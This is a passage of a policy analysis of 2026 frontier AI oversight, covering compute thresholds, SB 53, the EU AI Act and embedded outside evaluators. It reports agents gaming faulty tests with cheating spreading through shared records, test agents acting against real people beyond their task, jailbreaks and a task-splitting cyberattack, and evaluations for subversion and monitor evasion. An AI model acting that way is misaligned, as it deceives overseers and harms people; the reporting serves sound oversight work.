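| Agents whose developers disclosed no internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with published capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |
| Agents with no documented guardrails | 9 of 30 |

Tools for building business agents were the least transparent, with 66 percent of their safety items empty, compared with 44 percent for chat products. The four agents with their own system cards all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also make the underlying models. Nearly all the others ran on models from the same three companies. A builder can cite the model's system card, but the tests it describes may not have included the builder's tools.

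Staufer and colleagues use HubSpot's Breeze agents to illustrate the problem. HubSpot, a business software company, provides templates that customers use to set up agents, and OpenAI supplies the models. The researchers describe the finished agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, and neither can fully see what the other contributed. HubSpot reported an outside security test but gave no method or results. Its agents mostly work inside company databases, which limits the damage they can do outside.

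An empty item in the index means only that the researchers found no public information. The company may have done the test without publishing it. The researchers did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used broader selection criteria and also found plenty of information on capabilities but little on safety. We can't learn much from either edition about builders like the bookkeeping firm, because the later edition, for 2025, included only agents with many users or an important developer and excluded those that companies use only in-house.

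### The case for leaving it to the builder

There is a good argument for giving the builder most of this responsibility. The bookkeeping firm knows how much money its agent can move and which payments would look odd. It can lower the agent's payment limit, require a person to approve any change of bank details, or delete the agent's memory each week. Any of these would probably do more to prevent the fraud than another month of testing by the model's developer. This fits the principle that responsibility follows control, which makes the builder responsible for an agent's permissions.

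Developers also could not test every combination of tools. A builder who can switch each of ten tools on or off has 1,024 possible sets (2¹⁰). The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so testing the sets one at a time would take about 80 years. A developer can test a few representative sets, but someone else will have to assess the rest.

Supporters of this view add that ordinary law already applies. A builder that sells a carelessly made product may break its contract or face a negligence claim. The EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, and its preamble excludes purely financial loss. The bookkeeping firm's clients would need another legal basis for their claims.

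Liability also works only if the builder can pay. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) reports that the insurers AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley were seeking to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks from coverage. A small firm without insurance could go bankrupt after one serious failure and leave its victims without compensation.

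The argument for the builder is therefore strongest for ordinary losses that the builder can foresee and afford. It is weaker when the danger comes from a property of the model that only the developer has measured, and weaker still when the builder controls only one of several agents.

### How cheating spread among agents

Many products now use several agents that build on one another's work. The Code lists collusion between AI systems, poor coordination and interaction with other AI among the possible sources of risk that signatories should consider. It does not prescribe a test for these sources of risk, and most published evaluations examine one agent at a time.

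*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on why this matters. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked, and registered the designs and predictions in advance.

The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to bypass the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking the rule against bypassing tests, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

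Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's submissions, which an automatic check labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In other experiments, Vaid planted the same cheat and changed only the label. Adding one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent.

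Rejecting the cheats did not solve the problem either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Even when a cheat had been rejected, they could still see working code that passed the faulty test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. It was 44 percent among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12 percent after the same number of rounds. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem, so the cheating did not persist in the networks. In a different experiment,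 agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation. There, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

These figures come from a narrow setting. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the first 14 experiments used a single OpenAI model. The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking of the models may be different elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

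The most awkward result for assurance concerns one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents without it, who had an empty team record, cheated in 4 of 68. A builder could add such a sentence in a minute and would be unlikely to report it to a regulator as a material change.

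Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work, and that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. A model's developer can follow the first recommendation before release, but only the builder of the finished product can apply the second to it. If the agents belong to different companies, it may be unclear who controls the record they share. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also shared a message board, but one company ran them, so investigators knew whose logs to request.

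### Incidents with more than one cause

EU reporting rules may struggle with failures that several agents cause together. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the Commission drafted guidelines for doing so. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argued in January 2026 that the draft assumed each incident came from a single system and a single occurrence. They cited pricing software at German petrol stations, where prices rose as the programs reacted to one another, although no company had told its program to collude. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacting to each other erased nearly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes.

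Both examples involve older and simpler software than today's agents, so they show that the mechanism is real but not how often it will occur. A third example is closer to today's agents. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that state-linked attackers had split a cyberattack into small, innocent-looking tasks and used its model Claude to carry them out. No single task would clearly have been a reportable incident under the draft.

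The criticism applies to the draft guidelines more than to the Act, whose definition of a serious incident includes harm a system causes indirectly. The Code is better suited to complicated cases, because signatories must report the chain of events behind an incident and any related patterns they have detected. But if agents built on two companies' models cause harm together, each signatory reports what it knows about its own model. The AI Office would then have to recognise that the two reports describe the same event.

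The builders of those agents may not have to report anything for now. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define those systems to December 2027. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its start date may not have moved, but it is hard to see how a national authority could enforce it before the definition applies.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also asked that users, researchers and whistleblowers have a way to report such failures. The Commission's complaints tool and whistleblower channel partly meet that request. An outsider can now tell the AI Office that two agents seem to be reacting to each other, but will rarely have the logs to prove it.

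## Which developers, models and harms fall below the legal thresholds?

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has few duties under the frontier regimes. A company that trains its own model may also have few, because the model's training compute or the company's revenue is below a threshold, or because the company has not signed a voluntary commitment.

| Regime | Who or what is covered | Can officials add a model below the line? |
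|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | General-purpose models from about 10^23 operations | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Models above 10^25 operations | Yes, by designation |
| State laws, lighter tier | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations | No |
| State laws, stricter tier | The same developers, if revenue exceeds $500 million | No |
| Code of Practice and Seoul commitments | Companies that sign | No |
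| British and American testing | Companies that agree to give access | No |

Exceeding the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets the test in Article 51 of the AI Act, which is whether its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider can argue that its model doesn't meet the test. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

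CSIS describes a draft of California's SB 53 that would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The legislature would still have had to pass a new law to cover them. The final bill omitted this provision.

### How to count training operations

Developers estimate their own training computation. One of the two usual methods is the Commission's formula of six operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only part of the network for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in that part.

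DeepSeek reports that V3, the model underneath R1, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for example. Its main training run therefore took about 6 × 37×10^9 × 14.8×10^12 = 3.3×10^24 operations, which is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's.

The second method starts from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. Together they perform 8×10^18 operations per second, or about 6.2×10^25 in 90 days. The run would pass California's threshold after 145 days. An outsider who knows how many chips the company owns, but not how long the run lasted, can't tell whether the model exceeds the threshold.

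Newer training methods complicate the count of a model's training computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that the initial training run accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the total when the EU drafted its Act. Developers now rely much more on reasoning training, synthetic data and distillation. The rules often leave out some of the computation these methods use, though California's total includes training after the initial run.

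### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Each year, developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected in an older forecast that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations needed, and part comes from better algorithms, which reduce it.

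Suppose better algorithms cut the training operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year (a hypothetical rate). A model that takes 2×10^26 operations in 2026, twice California's threshold, could be matched with about 7×10^25 in 2027, 2×10^25 in 2028 and 7×10^24 in 2029, which is below the EU's threshold.

Companies are also training with more computation, so the number of models above any fixed threshold grows. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of them will be far behind the frontier by then. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt weaker models, but it would also exempt more of the capable models that were trained efficiently.

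### Most of the 2026 Claude models were below California's line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, cites a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting that later training doesn't put these models over the threshold.

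SB 53 covers Anthropic if its largest model is above the law's threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the statutory definition of a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold. One such model is enough, even if the company never releases it. Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that Mythos and Fable were among them. Anthropic publishes documents to meet SB 53's requirements, so it appears to accept that it is covered. Its revenue puts it in the stricter tier.

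That status imposes few duties for the smaller models, because nearly every duty in the statute concerns the developer's *frontier models*, and a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't one.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Does it reach a Claude model below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No, the framework has to apply only to frontier models |
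| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No |
| Summarise risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Avoid false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Probably not, since the law defines that risk through frontier models |
| Run an anonymous channel for staff concerns | Large frontier developers | The channel must exist, but the law's catastrophic risks come from frontier models |

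Suppose a Claude model trained with 6×10^25 operations helped someone release a chemical weapon. Anthropic would apparently have no duty to report this to California under SB 53, because the model is below the law's compute threshold. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so the result there should be similar. The EU's full duties would apply, because its threshold is 10^25 operations.

Anthropic's policy is to cover every released model in its Risk Reports, which fills much of this gap in practice. But SB 53 was supposed to make this kind of voluntary promise enforceable. If Anthropic put the promise in the framework SB 53 requires, it's unclear whether California could enforce it for a model below the legal threshold.

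If a company builds several models from one very large training run, the operations in that run count towards each model's total, which could put some of them over a legal threshold.

### Epoch's earlier count

Outsiders had already struggled to find models above California's 10^26 threshold. According to CSIS, Epoch AI tracked only three in May 2026: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. Around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch had earlier projected that about ten models would be above 10^26 by 2026, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

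All three models came out in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so their developers owed no transparency reports for them unless they later released substantially modified versions. None of the models that outsiders could place above the threshold in May had clearly triggered this reporting requirement, which is the law's main public duty.

The count is probably too low, since developers rarely publish the figures and Epoch can only count models it can estimate. Estimates for newer models are rough. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, gives a guess of 1.3×10^27 operations for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", which would be 13 times California's threshold. Kaplan's remark about high estimates is a reason to treat that number with caution, but not proof that it is wrong.

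CSIS infers from Epoch's count that SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI, but CSIS treats the revenue test as a condition for any coverage. Under the statute, revenue only determines whether a developer falls in the stricter or the lighter tier.

### Rich companies with little revenue

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less stays in the lighter tier, where it doesn't have to publish a safety framework and faces no civil penalty. The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a large group can't avoid the stricter tier by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

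However, the test measures sales, and a company can train a very large model with investors' money. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations. If it had, it would be in the lighter tier and would not have to publish a transparency report unless it released the model.

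The test also lags because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company that earned $200 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 would not enter the stricter tier until January 2029.

A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would base its threshold on spending instead. According to CSIS, it would apply to developers that spent more than $5 million on computation for a model and more than $100 million for all their models over the previous year. The second condition accounts for the experiments before a cheap final training run. CSIS thinks the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, since its reported cost was only about $6 million. A spending threshold would cover a well-funded company with no sales, but falling computing prices would weaken it, just as better algorithms weaken a threshold based on the number of operations.

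### Companies outside by choice or by place

The European Commission's first list of Code signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it has not promised to assess the Code's four compulsory risks or to update its reports every six months. To make Meta do either, the Commission would have to argue that the Act's general wording requires it.

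The list of Seoul signatories is a little broader. It includes three Chinese companies (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI), but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. METR found that twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, and these three Chinese companies were not among them.

Like the EU Act, SB 53 can apply to foreign companies. Kilpatrick Townsend reads it as covering developers outside California if people in the state can use their models. But a penalty would be much harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets there.

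The question of enforcement may never arise for DeepSeek's V3 and R1, because V3's main training run was well below both compute thresholds and the further training that produced R1 was small by comparison. Unless the Commission designates these models, DeepSeek has at most the EU's basic duties for them, despite the weak safeguards that CAISI found in its models. This applies only to V3 and R1, since DeepSeek's newer models may have been trained with far more computation.

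### Which harms count

Even a model above every line can cause harm that the law doesn't cover. For a risk to be catastrophic under the state laws, a single incident must pass the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
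- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very serious events. An $800 million cyberattack falls below the damage threshold. If a chatbot encouraged 60 people to kill themselves over a year, those deaths would probably count as 60 separate incidents, each too small to qualify. If a criminal gang used a model to plan a $2 billion attack and directed every step itself, the attack might not count because the gang's direction would be human oversight.

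The vetoed SB 1047 was broader. According to CSIS, its damage threshold was $500 million, and it also covered grave harm to public safety and security. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Wiener says Newsom should have chosen that bill. The bill's public safety clause might have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but its lower damage threshold wouldn't have, because the break-in caused limited losses.

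The EU's definition of systemic risk has no numerical threshold. Article 3(65) covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. CSIS groups large-scale manipulation and fundamental rights together as societal risks that the EU adds. Under the Code, however, signatories must always assess harmful manipulation, but for fundamental rights they first decide whether the model poses a systemic risk.

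Company frameworks can set a higher threshold for severe harm than state laws do. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 200 people could count as a catastrophe under California law without meeting OpenAI's definition.

| Harm | Code of Practice | State laws, above the casualty or damage line | Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
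|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Always assessed | Covered | All three |
| Cyberattacks | Always assessed | Only without meaningful human oversight | Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Loss of control | Always assessed | Covered | Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI; the others cover parts of the problem |
| Harmful manipulation | Always assessed | Not listed | Google DeepMind only |
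| Violations of fundamental rights | Considered, then assessed if systemic | Not listed | None |

Fundamental rights appear in only one regime. None clearly covers mass unemployment, though an EU signatory could classify it as a systemic risk. Lawful military use is also largely outside their scope. California's definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

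### The case for high thresholds

Many of these exclusions are deliberate. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the revenue threshold, then $100 million, was meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, raised the same concern about a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his warning that the bill's 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

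Regulators also have limited time. Suppose an office gives each model one 20-day evaluation, and a team works 220 days a year. Evaluating the 18 or so models in Epoch's May count would take fewer than two teams. Evaluating the number forecast for 2028 at the same 10^25 threshold would take between 9 and 28 teams. If the office had only three teams, a lower threshold could mean worse scrutiny of the models most likely to be dangerous.

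*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the use of training compute on similar grounds, as a first filter for finding models worth a closer look. It argues that models above the threshold should be evaluated, and that the results should determine what safeguards they need. It also recommends that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

Legal thresholds can still miss dangerous models, as Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned that the bill's focus on large, expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised ones became just as dangerous. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 2×10^24 operations. As a precaution, its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other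 complex organisms. None of the state laws would have required them to consider the risk, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models might not apply either, because Evo 2 is specialised.

The thresholds may soon change. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The Governor's office recommended baseline standards for all AI companies in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

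California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A count of operations meets the first two criteria fairly well, but it meets the third poorly if outsiders overestimated the computation used for Claude models until Anthropic corrected them.

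## Who outside the company checks a frontier model?

Outsiders overestimated how much computation went into the Claude models because only Anthropic had the real figures. Most outside checks on a frontier model also depend on information held by its developer. An outsider needs either the developer's permission or a legal power to get access, and the terms of access determine what the outsider can see, what it can publish and whether a bad result has any consequence.

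| Outside checker | Basis of its access | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developer's agreement | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Developer's agreement | No |
| US review before release | Voluntary request, with export controls in the background | Not formally, but the government restricted two models in June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model |
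| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | State law | No |
| METR, Apollo Research and other private assessors | Agreement with the company | No |

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has access only to the models that developers choose to share. The UK government says AISI tests models before and after release and reports its findings to the developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results.

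The trends report is more useful for following the field than for judging a particular release. The UK government describes it as "not intended to make policy recommendations". AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. Finding a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, took them minutes with one generation of models but several hours with a later one. A developer could receive a finding like this a week before launch and still release the model. It could also offer AISI less access next time, which gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. This incentive is an inference from the arrangement, and there is no public evidence that AISI has softened a result.

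Government testing can also cause incidents. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. The EU Code and the state laws place reporting duties on developers, so none of them clearly required AISI to report the incident.

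CAISI likewise relies on the cooperation of the five developers that have agreements with it, except when it tests open-weight models such as DeepSeek's.

### Washington's review before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second American route to outside review. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Section 3 of the order tells the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review and give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

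Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its export control directive against Anthropic, which the Brennan Center (2026) calls "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes that decision to pressure from the administration.

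Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes from these two cases that the United States now has licensing in practice. Commentators with quite different politics had reached the same view. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme was really compulsory approval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

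A developer can still release a model without asking anyone, so "licensing" is too strong a word if it means a legal requirement. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to ask first. The critics are right in that sense, and the arrangement also lacks what makes an ordinary licence predictable, such as published criteria and a route of appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and was still refusing to release information about it in November. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* treats the order as part of a wider preference for executive discretion over ordinary rules, and Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy".

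Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing why the government acted. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that officials were not very worried about Fable and were continuing a feud over Anthropic's limits on military use. The commentator still accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases. Outsiders have no published test result that could support or weaken the suspicion.

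The framework also seems narrow. Its benchmark measures hacking, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens might not qualify for review. This is an inference from the published part of the order, since the details are classified.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the only body in the table with a published legal power both to demand access to a model and to take it off the market, but it is short of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit just before the powers took effect. That is about two people for each of the 18 or so models above the EU's computation threshold in May. If the unit doesn't grow and the number of models rises as forecast, there will be roughly three to nine models for each person by the end of 2028.

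The Office began by requesting information from providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. It asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties to evaluate models, reduce risk and report incidents. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office's later questions about the summer's incidents went further into security and monitoring. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

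With so few staff, the Office has to rely heavily on tests by others. The Code of Practice normally requires a signatory to have independent outside evaluators test a systemic-risk model before release, but Appendix 3.5 contains two exceptions. One is for "similarly safe or safer" models. The other applies when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, but failed to appoint any. The company must then explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions.

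The second exception is reasonable for a small company that nobody has time to help. It could also become common, because few organisations can test for the most serious risks and the number of models is growing faster than the number of people who can examine them. Regimes also share evaluators. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, partners with AISI, and gives technical assistance to the AI Office. If METR's methods missed a danger, several regimes could miss it too, as they could when they rely on one company's framework.

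### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, a risk can depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, which testing the model alone can't show.

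In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. The companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The two programmes that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees work in the company's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it has no veto over what METR publishes. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and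 the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors may work inside a bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, finds the comparison misleading because METR is understaffed and has only the authority Anthropic gives it, which can be revoked. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit the company.

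The point about authority is hard to answer, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The point about independence is less clear. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports more than once despite its ties. Those ties might still affect which questions it asks, which would be hard for an outsider to detect.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for subversion, defined as a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment and controls or those of its successors. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning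 behind it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the other terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have privileged access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce is unusually open about the restrictions, stating that this access is "not comparable" to employee-like access.

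| | METR's assessment at Anthropic, August to October | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Main access | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
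| Further limit on publishing | None known | Staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |
| Can the assessor disclose that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The ban on results about internal-only models is more serious, because the public has few other ways to learn about those models. If Transluce found that one of them routinely deceived its supervisors, Transluce could not publish the result, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings. The committee oversees OpenAI but is part of the organisation it would be judging.

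NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it but is not on a list of approved contacts. Employees are less likely to raise a worry about a model if the company has to be told first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and says staff are the people who "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

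### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that argued Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, which relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

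In the public version of its next Risk Report, released in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. A doubling could have put the company over its own threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under double. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

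METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not false, but it omitted the doubt about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. That doubt was consistent with METR's view that the company had plausibly crossed it by mid-July. An outsider would have needed access to both versions to find the difference.

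The public report was also out of date when it appeared. It described the situation as of 15 July, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks a month's delay is now quite long. He notes that the highest-scoring model in the report on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers was unreleased. It scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

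On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. The team read internal records and spoke to staff, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

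The main measurement used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

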